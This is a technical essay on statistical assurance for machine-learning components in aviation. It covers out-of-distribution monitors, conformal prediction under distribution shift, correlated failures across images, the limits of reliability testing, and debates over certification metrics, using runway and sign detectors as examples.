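EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data as a supplement for conditions such as the limits of the flight envelope. These experiments support that preference, but real data are scarce. *LARD* (2023), the first version of the data set, contained 103 labelled images from real landings, though Chigot and colleagues put the number at 1,800. Even a perfect score on 103 independent images would only show that the miss rate is below 2.9% at 95% confidence. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) reports that the surroundings of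 a runway look very similar in real footage and in its synthetic copies, but a network may rely on textures that a person would not notice.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs in flight

The component could also check each image as it arrives and reject those that look unfamiliar. An out-of-distribution detector gives every image a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* cites several kinds. Some measure how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those of the nearest training images. Others compute an energy from the network's raw scores v:

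**energy = −log Σᵢ exp(vᵢ)**

A high energy suggests an unfamiliar image. The energy uses information that softmax discards. If all the raw scores rise by the same amount, the softmax confidence stays the same but the energy falls.

Researchers commonly report two metrics for these detectors. The first is the area under the *ROC curve* (AUROC). The curve plots the share of unfamiliar images the detector flags against the share of familiar images it flags by mistake, for every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The second metric is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images. Some papers instead choose the threshold that lets 95% of the familiar images pass, then report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass.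 An applicant therefore has to state which version a figure refers to.

Both metrics depend heavily on the unfamiliar images in the test. Suppose the scores of familiar images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unfamiliar images follow a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation but a higher mean. The values in the second column are invented.

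| Unfamiliar images in the test | Mean score | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor photographs | 5 | 0.9998 | 0.04% | 99.6% |
| Runway signs at night | 3 | 0.98 | 8.8% | 75% |
| Signs half covered in snow | 1 | 0.76 | 74% | 9% |

All three rows describe the same detector. A team that tested it only on indoor photographs could report an almost perfect result, although the camera on a taxiing aircraft will never see indoor scenes. The last column is closer to operational use, because an aircraft has one threshold, which the developers have to set without knowing what unfamiliar images the camera will capture. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per image may be too high, because with twelve images per sign and independent alarms, about 11% of familiar signs would trigger at least one.

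The images that look most like the training data are the hardest for the monitor to catch. Suppose 1% of the signs are half covered in snow, the sign detector misses half of these, and the outcome is the same for every image of a given sign. If 91% of the snowy signs pass the monitor, the component misses signs without warning at a rate of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.91, or about 4.6 × 10⁻³. This is more than twenty times the allowed rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, before counting any ordinary misses.

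For their traffic-detection system, Cima and colleagues propose several monitors with different strengths. One checks explicit operating parameters, such as altitude, speed, location and time of day. Another computes image properties, such as brightness, contrast and entropy, for the whole image and for parts of it, because glare can hide an aircraft in one corner of an otherwise good picture. They warn that brightening a dark image does not restore the lost detail. The image still differs from a normal one, but in a property that the monitor may not track.

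A learned discriminator would cover what these simple measures miss. It could use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If the rebuilt image differs greatly from the original, the original is probably unlike the images the autoencoder was trained on. Developers can test a discriminator without labels, but they still face the problem of choosing unfamiliar images to test it with.

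Cima and colleagues ask developers to quantify the remaining probability that a detector misses an unfamiliar input. They treat the detector as an essential part of the ML component, whereas the designers of an automated taxiing system they describe included an autoencoder but did not trust it to enforce safety. Cima and colleagues' stricter approach is more consistent, because the performance guarantee holds only for familiar inputs. But developers would need to know the detector's miss rate, which they can measure only for kinds of unfamiliar images that someone has thought of.

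### Correcting for a shift

Supporters of conformal prediction have replies to the charge that their guarantee disappears when conditions change. *Weighted* conformal prediction gives more weight to the calibration examples that are more common in operation. The weight of an input is the ratio of its two probabilities:

**w(x) = P_operation(x) / P_calibration(x)**

The threshold is then the smallest score q for which:

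**Σᵢ w(xᵢ)·1[sᵢ ≤ q] ≥ (1 − α)·(Σᵢ w(xᵢ) + w(x_new))**

Suppose 10% of a team's 1,000 calibration images were taken at night, but 40% of operation takes place at night. Each night image gets a weight of 4 and each day image a weight of 0.67. This restores the coverage guarantee, but the 100 night images now have a large influence on the threshold. A common measure of the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls from 1,000 to 500.

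The method assumes that the true answers still depend on the inputs in the same way and that the team knows the weights. It also needs some calibration data for every condition in operation, because no finite weight can make up for a complete lack of night images, for example. A team can use flight schedules to estimate the weights for a listed condition such as night. To estimate weights for the appearance of an image, it would have to train a classifier to distinguish calibration images from operational ones and turn the classifier's output into weights. If the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, as it might with X-Plane images and photographs, none of the calibration images are useful.

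*Adaptive* conformal prediction, which Muthali and colleagues used for their forecasts of other vehicles, makes no assumption about the distribution. It changes the working miss rate αₜ after each prediction:

**αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ·(α − errₜ)**

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by 0.001. If the working rate starts at 10%, the actual miss rate over T predictions differs from the target by at most about 0.91/(γT), so guaranteeing a difference of no more than one percentage point takes about 9,100 predictions.

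This holds for any sequence of images, including one with a sudden change to fog, but only on average over the whole sequence. The system could miss the runway on every image of one foggy approach and still meet the average because of better results on later flights. A camera system may also never receive the true answers that the adjustment needs. EASA excludes models that learn in service, so an applicant would also have to persuade it that a self-adjusting margin does not count as such learning.

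Defenders of learning-theory bounds can add a term for the shift. Since each input either causes an error or does not, the error rate can't change by more than the total probability that moves from some inputs to others:

**|E_operation − E_test| ≤ ½·Σₓ |P_operation(x) − P_test(x)|**

The right-hand side is the *total variation distance*. In the four-image example, 0.05 of the probability moved from clear daylight to low sun at the second airport, and the failure probability rose by exactly 0.05, so the bound can't be tighter without information about which inputs cause errors.

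For the sign detector, an exact binomial test gave an upper limit of 4.3%, and the detector just passed the eight-of-twelve rule at 5%, so the distance between the test and operational distributions would have to be below about 0.007, which is far too demanding. The safety assessment needs an upper limit on the distance, but a discriminator gives only a lower one. If it correctly classifies a fraction a of an equal mix of test and operational images, the distance is at least 2a − 1, so even 51% accuracy proves a distance of at least 0.02. A discriminator that does no better than guessing doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better one might succeed.

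The distance also counts differences that don't matter. A classifier could probably tell X-Plane images from photographs almost every time, which would put the distance near 1 and make the bound useless. Yet Chigot and colleagues' synthetic training images worked about as well as real ones by day. Theorists of domain adaptation use a narrower distance, which counts only differences that could make two models from the same family disagree. Their bound also includes the error of the best single model on both kinds of data, and estimating that term requires labelled images from operation.

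### Monitoring with thresholds fixed in advance

The remaining option is to collect data in operation and compare them with the assumptions made in development, using limits set before entry into service, as EASA asks under SA-02 and SA-03. Setting the limits beforehand stops an operator from explaining away a bad result. The limits also have to allow for repeated checks. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year.

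A shift takes a long time to show up in the error count because errors are rare. At an airline with 400 flights a week and two signs per flight, a detector that exactly meets its allowance would lose only about three signs in 19 weeks. If the airline set an alarm at seven lost signs over that period, the chance of a false alarm would be about 3%. But if the true loss rate had doubled, the airline would miss the change about 60% of the time.

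Changes in the inputs show up much sooner. If the developers assumed 10% of flights would be at night and the real figure is 20%, the airline would record about 80 night flights in the first week instead of 40, which is far outside normal variation. The airline can see this without knowing any of the true answers. But a change in the inputs may be harmless, and the airline can only count conditions it records.

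To measure errors, the airline also needs the true answers, and it may be able to get them without human labelling. Chigot and colleagues labelled their real images automatically, using the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runways. The airline could do the same after each flight, and perhaps extend the method to taxiway signs with surveyed positions. Some labels would be wrong, for instance when a cloud hides the runway or the camera is badly calibrated. Bougacha and colleagues found that public runway coordinates are often wrong by several metres, enough to make labels for the runway corners unusable, so they had to correct the coordinates for each image source.

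A random sample of flights from the shadow operations in EASA's latest draft would come from actual operation, so testers would not need synthetic images or a list of background types to represent it. The sample would still represent only the airports, seasons and cameras in the trial. If an airline ran the trial in summer, for example, the sample would contain no snow-covered signs.

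## Whether averages can vouch for rare and clustered failures

Miss rates, calibration errors and coverage levels average over easy and hard inputs, so a model can score well overall and still fail every time in a particular condition. Defenders of these metrics can reply that the safety objective is also an average, since the FAA defines it over all the hours that aircraft of a type will fly. A detector that misses every sign in low sun still meets its allowed failure rate if low sun is rare enough.

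This reply works only if the detector's failures are independent of those of the other safeguards. Suppose the sign detector misses 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs and pilots miss one in a thousand. If their misses are independent, both miss a sign with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷. Now suppose all the detector's misses occur in low sun, which affects 1% of encounters and makes pilots miss 5% of signs. The detector then misses 2% of signs in low sun, and the overall probability that both miss a sign is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10⁻⁵, fifty times the earlier figure, although neither average has changed.

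Failures can also cluster in ordinary conditions. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) used a flight simulator to study a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line using camera images. They trained it on clear noon scenes and fitted a second model, a *Gaussian process*, to predict the network's error with a standard deviation. On new images from clear and overcast noons, 91% of the actual errors lay within two predicted standard deviations, fairly close to the ideal 95%.

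In one clear noon run of about 1,200 images, the predicted uncertainty was abnormally high for the first 350 or so, and some errors still fell outside the two-standard-deviation range. Asaadi and colleagues conclude that neither model could be trusted there, and suspect that they had sampled the training environment too thinly. Breaking the results down by weather would not have revealed this stretch, because the weather was the same as in training. A monitor can sometimes use high predicted uncertainty to catch a cluster like this that an average hides.

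### Twelve images of the same sign

With Pai's limit of 10% missed images and threshold of six detections out of twelve, the system loses about 5 signs in 100,000 if misses are independent, but one in ten if all twelve images share the same outcome.

A simple model covers the range between these extremes. In a share c of encounters, all twelve images have the same outcome, and in the rest the misses are independent:

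**P(sign lost) = c · 0.1 + (1 − c) · 5 × 10⁻⁵**

In this model, c is also the correlation between the outcomes for any two images of one sign.

| Correlation c | Probability of losing the sign | Multiple of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 0.0015 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of just 0.0015 uses up the whole allowance. The system takes its twelve images within about 1.2 seconds, so glare or a dirty lens would probably affect all of them.

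Pai argues that random misses lie between the worst case, a detector that consistently fails, and the ideal case, one that is always right. Requirements derived from random misses would then be the minimum needed. But a detector that misses every image of one sign in ten, and no others, meets the 10% limit per image and still loses those signs. It fails only the separate requirement for the whole component. Engineers can therefore claim the improvement from post-processing that they measure on real image sequences, but not the factor of 2,000 that the binomial formula gives. Spreading the images over a longer time would reduce the correlation between misses, but the aircraft's stopping distance leaves little time for that.

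### How much a long recording is worth

Dependence also makes test sets smaller than they look. If a team records m frames on each approach, and the outcomes for any two frames of one approach have correlation ρ, then N frames give an average as precise as this many independent ones:

**N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)**

Take 100,000 frames from 500 approaches, so that m = 200.

| Correlation within an approach | Effective number of frames | Standard error of a 10% miss rate |
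|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.09 points |
| 0.01 | about 33,400 | 0.16 points |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 0.43 points |
| 0.5 | about 1,000 | 0.95 points |
| 1 | 500 | 1.34 points |

If frames from the same approach had a correlation of 0.5, doubling the frames recorded on each approach would add the equivalent of only two or three independent frames, while doubling the number of approaches would add about 1,000. With the same correlation within each flight, the 3,488 test images that Durand and colleagues collected on nine flights would be equivalent to about 18 independent images.

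A team can estimate ρ by comparing how much the miss rate varies between approaches with how much it would vary by chance. This requires some misses. A test without failures is the quickest way to demonstrate a low rate, but it gives no information about whether failures would have clustered.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe clustering with the *Klotz model*. It has two parameters: x is the overall failure probability, and λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure. The chance of passing n trials without a failure is:

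**P(no failure) = (1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ) · x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹**

The table applies this to a component with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻³, the limit that a test of 2,995 trials is meant to enforce.

| λ | Average run of failures | Chance of passing 2,995 trials | Trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 5% | 2,995 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% | about 6,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 74% | about 29,900 |
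| 0.99 | 100 | 97% | about 299,000 |

Long runs of failures are bad for the aircraft and make an unreliable component more likely to pass testing. If λ equals 1, a test of any length provides no more evidence than a single trial.

### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Even if the trials are independent, demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10⁹ trials without a failure. An airline with 400 flights a week would need about 144,000 years at one trial per flight. A camera at 30 frames per second produces that many frames in just over three years, but those frames would be far from independent.

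Two papers from 1993 made this case for conventional software. In the NASA study *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure of a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

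They also examined whether developers could extrapolate from the improvement after each bug removal. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug removals. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 removals, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain this pattern in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and contributes less to the failure rate. In test data from one command and control system, mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so earlier evidence no longer fully applies. Retraining a network raises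 the same concern, because it can change the response to any image.

Their main argument is Bayesian. An assessor begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with test results. For an assessor who begins with no relevant knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is:

**P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours would require 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing. To claim more, an assessor needs strong evidence from elsewhere, such as the record of the development process. But even if all ten previous products of a process had met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives the next one only an 11/12 (92%) chance of meeting its own.

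This result is awkward for conventional software too, since authorities accept level A software based on its development process. But that process is backed by decades of service experience, and trained networks have no comparable record.

Butler and Finelli identify one exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the 10⁻⁹ target in about 1.3 years. A network that imitates an existing algorithm and runs only occasionally might qualify, because testers can check its outputs against the algorithm's. A camera system does not qualify, because it processes many images per second and must be tested on real scenes.

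### Including doubt about independence

Later work examines how far an assessor can rely on a test whose trials might be dependent. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor makes only a few statements about the prior, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its target". Of the priors that fit these statements, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. Salako and Zhao extend the method so that the assessor can also state a probability that failures cluster.

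Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the sign-detection component loses one sign in 100,000 and otherwise expects it to lose one in 1,000. The component then handles 10,000 encounters without a loss. If the encounters are independent, confidence in the lower rate rises to 99.9994%. Now suppose the assessor allows a 1% chance that losses cluster completely. In the worst case, this 1% falls entirely within the 10% chance that the component has the higher loss rate, and clustering would let such a component almost certainly pass the test. Confidence in the lower rate then rises to only 98.8%.

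More testing doesn't help here. After 100,000 encounters without a loss, worst-case confidence falls to 97.1%, because even the good component would probably have lost a sign by then, which makes a bad component whose losses cluster a relatively better explanation of the perfect record. To be more confident, the assessor needs evidence about clustering, for example from an analysis of the situations in which the component fails.

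*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to assess claims about the failure probability per execution. Salako and Zhao applied this method to the protection system of a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They consider the assumption most reasonable when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings return to a fresh state between them. Encounters at different airports on different days nearly meet these conditions, but repeated encounters with one badly lit sign do not, even if they are weeks apart.

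### Guarantees for single images and for named conditions

A coverage guarantee would be more useful if it held for every image separately. Statisticians have proved that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the data.

If a group of nearly identical images of a sign makes up one billionth of operation, a calibration set of 1,000 images will almost certainly contain none of them. The set would therefore look the same whether the sign in those images was 40 or 400 metres away. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for this group, whatever the true distance, must include each possible distance with 90% probability, so its intervals would be too wide to be useful. This argument does not apply to inputs that recur exactly, such as the entries of a collision-avoidance table, because developers can check those one by one.

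A weaker aim is 90% coverage in every condition that makes up at least 1% of operation, including conditions that nobody has listed. Developers can achieve this by limiting the overall miss rate to 0.1%. Even if all the misses fell within one such condition, it would still have 90% coverage. But the prediction sets must be large enough for 99.9% overall coverage, and 95% confidence in that coverage requires 2,995 calibration points, compared with 29 for 90% overall coverage. Without further assumptions, no method can do much better.

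Developers can set a separate threshold for each condition they can name. The example below uses invented shares and miss rates, and treats the conditions as mutually exclusive. With a single threshold for all encounters, overall coverage is exactly 90%. The last column gives the average number of random encounters needed to collect 299 in each condition, enough to limit the miss rate there to 1% at 95% confidence.

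| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate with one threshold | Random encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 6% | 374 |
| Night | 15% | 20% | 1,993 |
| Rain | 4% | 40% | 7,475 |
| Low sun | 1% | 60% | 29,900 |

The 90% coverage figure is correct on average, but in low sun the prediction sets miss the true value more than half the time. Because low sun is rare, a team that collected encounters as they occurred would need about 29,900 to guarantee coverage in each condition, a hundred times the 299 needed for one overall guarantee. A team that deliberately sought out each condition would need only 1,196, or 299 for each of the four, because the number needed for a separate guarantee does not depend on how common the condition is. The low-sun sample would still have to represent low sun at different airports, angles and seasons.

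Testing combinations of conditions quickly requires a lot of data. A guarantee for night-time encounters covers only the average over dry and wet nights. If rainy nights make up 0.6% of encounters, the team needs almost 50,000 random encounters to collect 299 on rainy nights. Separate thresholds also don't help with a condition nobody has identified, such as whatever caused the unreliable stretch in Asaadi's clear noon run.

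The runway-detection study by Zouzou and colleagues has a 70% coverage target for runway images overall, but the position estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than three runway corners are visible. If incomplete crops clustered in one approach, the aircraft could lose its position estimate for much of that approach while overall coverage stayed on target.

### Whether a second model helps

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by duplicating them. If two detectors each have miss probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, then:

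**P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)**

Because of the second term, adding another detector can't reduce the miss rate by more than a factor of about 1/ρ. Suppose each detector has the miss rates in the table above, and their misses are independent within each condition. Both detectors then miss the same 1.9% of signs, compared with 1% if their misses were fully independent. The correlation is about 0.1, and it arises only because both detectors miss more signs in the same conditions.

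Littlewood and Strigini explain that when separate teams write programs from one specification, a failure of one version suggests that the input is difficult, which makes a failure of the other more likely. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on the same images could well share even more weaknesses.

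The failure probability of a redundant system depends on how correlated the failures of its versions are. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote once a second, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per run. If they fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anything from 0 to about 10⁻². A short test can't show whether the versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for a century without seeing a joint failure. They might conclude that the versions were independent, although joint failures would be about a thousand times more frequent than if they were.

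For modest targets, a team can measure joint failures directly. To show that both detectors lose the same sign no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the time, it would need 14,978 encounters without a joint loss, the same number as for a single detector with that target. Adding a second detector can therefore make the system safer without shortening the test. A different kind of sensor is more promising than a second network. For example, the system could compare a satellite position with a map of surveyed signs, which low sun would not affect, although the map may contain errors.

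### Searching for failures in simulation

In a simulator, testers can look for failures instead of waiting for them. *Importance sampling* deliberately draws more test cases from dangerous conditions and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of a case in operation and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate is:

**P(failure) ≈ (1/N) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)**

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a detector fails whenever a Gaussian disturbance exceeds four standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. Ten thousand ordinary simulations have only a 27% chance of producing a failure. If testers centre the disturbance on four standard deviations instead, about half the simulations fail, and a thousand of them are enough to estimate the probability to within about 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about seven million simulations for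 the same precision.

Testers must first find the dangerous region. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, developed a method for this and applied it to Xwing's runway detector. For a chosen glide slope angle and distance, a simulator generates an image, and the detector either finds the runway or doesn't. A Gaussian process learns from these results to predict the probability of failure for other combinations. It then chooses new test cases for three purposes:

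- to explore combinations where its prediction is uncertain
- to refine the boundary between success and failure
- to sample likely cases inside the predicted failure region

Moss and colleagues estimate the failure probability by importance sampling on the Gaussian process, which runs much faster than the simulator. The same search also finds the most likely failure, which engineers can investigate. They report more accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer samples. When they published the paper, the method was already supplementing the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

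This method is good for finding where a detector fails, but less reliable as evidence for a very low failure probability. The runway search varied only angle and distance, so it could not find a failure caused by glare. If the search misses a small failure region, the estimate will be too low without any warning. The estimate also depends on p(x). If low sun causes most failures and occurs twice as often as assumed, the true failure probability is almost twice the estimate. Finally, the detector may react differently to simulated and real images, as the cross-source experiments by Bougacha and colleagues suggest. More simulation would reduce the risk of missing a failure region, but not the other errors.

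### Keeping to modest targets

The most convincing reply is to use trained models only where testing can demonstrate the required reliability. Butler and Finelli think engineers can only lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and they like neither option. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. EASA's initial ceiling of assurance level C is consistent with this advice, although EASA gives other reasons for it.

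If the usual level C objective of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour applied in full to the ML component, its developers would need about 300,000 independent hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could collect these in one year of shadow operation, provided someone could check the outputs. If failures came in runs of ten hours, collecting enough independent hours would take about ten years.

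## Whether a standard should fix the metric, the threshold or the procedure

A developer who keeps to a modest target still has to know what to measure and which result is good enough. Aviation authorities already set the highest acceptable probability of each failure condition, and these limits apply to everyone. The dispute is about whether a standard should also set numbers for the trained model.

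Some think a standard should set common metrics and thresholds. EASA and Pai would instead have developers follow a procedure that produces different numbers for each safety assessment. Others think no single figure can justify certification, so they would base approval on the development process, the data and the system's architecture, and use metrics as supporting evidence.

### Common metrics and pass marks

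Common pass marks would stop applicants from choosing a metric after seeing the results. They would also let an authority compare products, and spare small companies from having to derive their own pass marks, which they may not be able to do.

The European space sector has something close to a general pass mark. ECSS, the body that writes its engineering standards, gives one in ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024). It uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

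**F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)**

As a rule of thumb, ECSS advises developers in its handbook to aim for a score above 0.9 and discard models that score below 0.8. It adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application and on how critical the model is. The handbook is guidance, and ECSS excludes the most critical category of software from it.

The runway-sign detector shows why the caveat is necessary. A detector with a recall of 0.82 and no false detections has an F1 score of 0.90, and so does one that finds every sign but has a precision of 0.82. Pai's rule requires a sign to be detected in at least six of twelve images. If misses are independent, the first detector would lose about one sign in 480, which is ten times its allowance, and the second would lose none.

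The score also depends on the mix of test images because it includes precision. For the earlier detector, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the score falls from 0.94 (very good by the rule of thumb) to 0.62 (worthless) when signs appear in one image in a hundred instead of half.

ECSS also describes a relative benchmark. No model can beat the *Bayes optimal error*, the lowest error that the available information allows. Nobody knows this error for a real task, so developers can compare the model with human experts or existing software instead. An authority could turn this into a pass mark such as "at least as good as pilots". That would be easy to explain, but a detector that met it could still miss the same signs that pilots miss, and would then add little protection.

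*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certification score for components at assurance level D. Reviewers and automated checks score the activities in four processes: development, verification and validation, quality assurance, and configuration management. A weighted sum of these scores gives a certification score from 0 to 100. The weights depend partly on the system's criticality, its autonomy and the complexity of the model. A score of 90 or more means "optimal assurance", and a score below 60 is "insufficient".

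The team tested the method on a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft. The checks found problems, including worse performance on noisy images and training data that lacked details about light and weather. The difficulty is in combining the scores, because good version control shouldn't make up for missed signs. With equal weights, a component that scored 40 for verification and 95 for each of the other three processes would reach 81, which counts as "strong assurance".

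Common numbers make more sense within a single function. Aviation already has *minimum operational performance standards*, which set safety-related requirements for particular kinds of equipment. According to Pai, the existing ones don't consider machine learning, but his method is meant to serve a similar purpose for trained models. ICAO's alert limits for satellite-guided approaches are another precedent. Runway-sign detectors all have much the same job, so a standard could reasonably fix their detection range, the permitted share of lost signs and the permitted rate of false alerts. This would be slow, since each function would need its own standard.

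### Numbers from each safety assessment

Pai's derivation for the sign detector is the most complete example of the second view. It produces ten written requirements, which cover the whole component, the confirmation rule and the model. But eight of the ten form four pairs, and each pair states the same limit twice, once as a failure and once as a success.

The required recall depends on what the rest of the component does with the model's output. With twelve images and independent misses, the binomial formula gives these values:

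| Detections needed to confirm a sign | Lowest recall that meets the allowance |
|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | about 0.83 |
| 6 of 12 | about 0.88 |
| 7 of 12 | about 0.92 |

A common pass mark of 0.9 would be too strict for the first design and too lenient for the third. The allowance also depends on the architecture. Pai's detector is part of a single channel that fails if any element fails, so each element gets a tighter limit than it might in a system with redundancy.

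Pai also sets the test's pass mark at a miss rate of 0.1, below the 0.124 that the safety objective allows, which leaves room for sampling error. A standard could require such a margin in every case without prescribing either number. It would also have to settle the vocabulary, because some textbooks call ε the "accuracy" and δ the "confidence", words that have other meanings in certification. Pai therefore calls ε the "tolerance" and δ a probabilistic bound.

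The weakness of this view is the freedom it gives applicants. The Poisson calculation in the earlier case study led to limits that were too loose, even though nobody was trying to cheat. A standard that prescribed the calculation would have prevented this, so there is a good case for fixing more than a list of steps.

*Learning Assurance Analysis for Further Certification Process of Machine Learning Techniques* (Pérez-Castán, Pérez Sanz and colleagues, 2022) followed EASA's process and still ended with a misleading headline figure. The team trained an air traffic conflict detection tool to predict how close two aircraft will come and whether they will pass within 10 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other, which the team calls a situation of interest. The data came from a sector of Zurich's airspace and contained 60,469 pairs of aircraft. Each of the 2.8 million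 samples describes one pair at one moment.

Accuracy, recall, precision and F1 were all 0.99, and the root-mean-square error of the predicted distance was 3.3 nautical miles. The distance error grew as two aircraft approached each other, although the team had expected predictions to improve. In the last predictions before the closest point, more than 7% of the errors were outliers. The team could not fully explain this, but many of the last samples came from pairs that were already moving apart or flying at different levels, which may account for some of it.

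Pérez-Castán and colleagues conclude that "one-size-fits-all" metrics are unacceptable when performance depends on the time of the prediction. Their results rule out a single average over time, but a standard could still require a common metric, such as the root-mean-square error, if developers reported it separately for, say, five minutes, two minutes and thirty seconds before the closest point, with a limit for each.

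The study also shows that the result depends on whether samples or pairs are counted. For 20.6% of the pairs, the classification changed at least once during the approach, so a controller would see a warning appear or disappear. These changes are compatible with 99% accuracy per sample, because 1% of 2.8 million samples is about 28,000 errors, enough for two in each of the roughly 12,500 such pairs.

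It was unclear what another figure measured. The team considered issuing an alert only when the classification and the predicted distance agreed. It reports that 99.9% of these combined predictions were correct, but that the tool missed 16% of the real situations of interest. It nevertheless describes the result as reducing missed and false alerts to 0.1%. The 99.9% is presumably the share of the tool's alerts that were correct, and it would satisfy a standard that required only a "success rate".

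### Process, data and architecture

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, argue that developers can already certify some trained models without new rules. They went through the objectives of DO-178C and related standards for level D, and found that a developer could meet all of them under certain assumptions:

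- The network learns only during development, and its parameters stay fixed in service.
- Engineers train it at system level, working from written requirements.
- They then hand the finished network to the software team as *low-level requirements*, the detailed design from which programmers write code.

The third assumption matters most. A network consists of simple arithmetic, so programmers can turn it directly into code. Nobody can trace its millions of weights to particular functions, which would normally violate DO-178C, but at level D the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply. Developers can use ordinary methods to meet the remaining objectives, which concern written high-level requirements, tests against them, and integration with the hardware.

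From level C upwards, the objectives for low-level requirements apply and the traceability problem returns. The argument therefore applies to the sign detector but not to the runway detector, whose failure Durand and colleagues graded as MAJOR.

Higher levels also require developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one random input can reach 100% coverage of a network's code, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights rather than on branches in the code. ECSS describes a substitute, *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that the test inputs activate. A developer could raise that figure by adding strange images until every neuron had been activated, whether or not the network answered correctly.

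Meeting the level D objectives doesn't establish how often a detector fails. If the high-level requirement says only that the component must detect "No Entry" signs up to 85 metres away, a team could cover it with a few successful test images. If it sets a maximum rate of lost signs, the team needs a statistical test. Any numerical threshold therefore has to come from the high-level requirements. Dmitriev seems to accept this, since the later case study with Dmitriev as first author derives a permitted miss rate from the safety objective. Pai adapted the sign detector from that study.

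Supporters of this view often organise their evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) assigns performance metrics to three parts of such a case: the sensor, the sensor with a guard that checks it, and the overall system. It warns that the "confidence" in many of these metrics is usually not confidence in the reliability of the device. For the sign detector, recall per image would support a claim about the model, but a claim about the whole system would need evidence of how often the alert and the pilot both fail.

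Asaadi and colleagues tried to put numbers into an assurance case. For their network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line, they express assurance as a probability distribution of the error. If the predicted error has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and someone sets a limit L on its size, the probability of staying within the limit is:

**P(|error| ≤ L) = Φ((L − μ)/σ) − Φ((−L − μ)/σ)**

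Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With an invented limit of 1.5 metres, a mean error of 0.5 metres and a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, the probability is 99.4%. Doubling the standard deviation lowers the probability to 89%.

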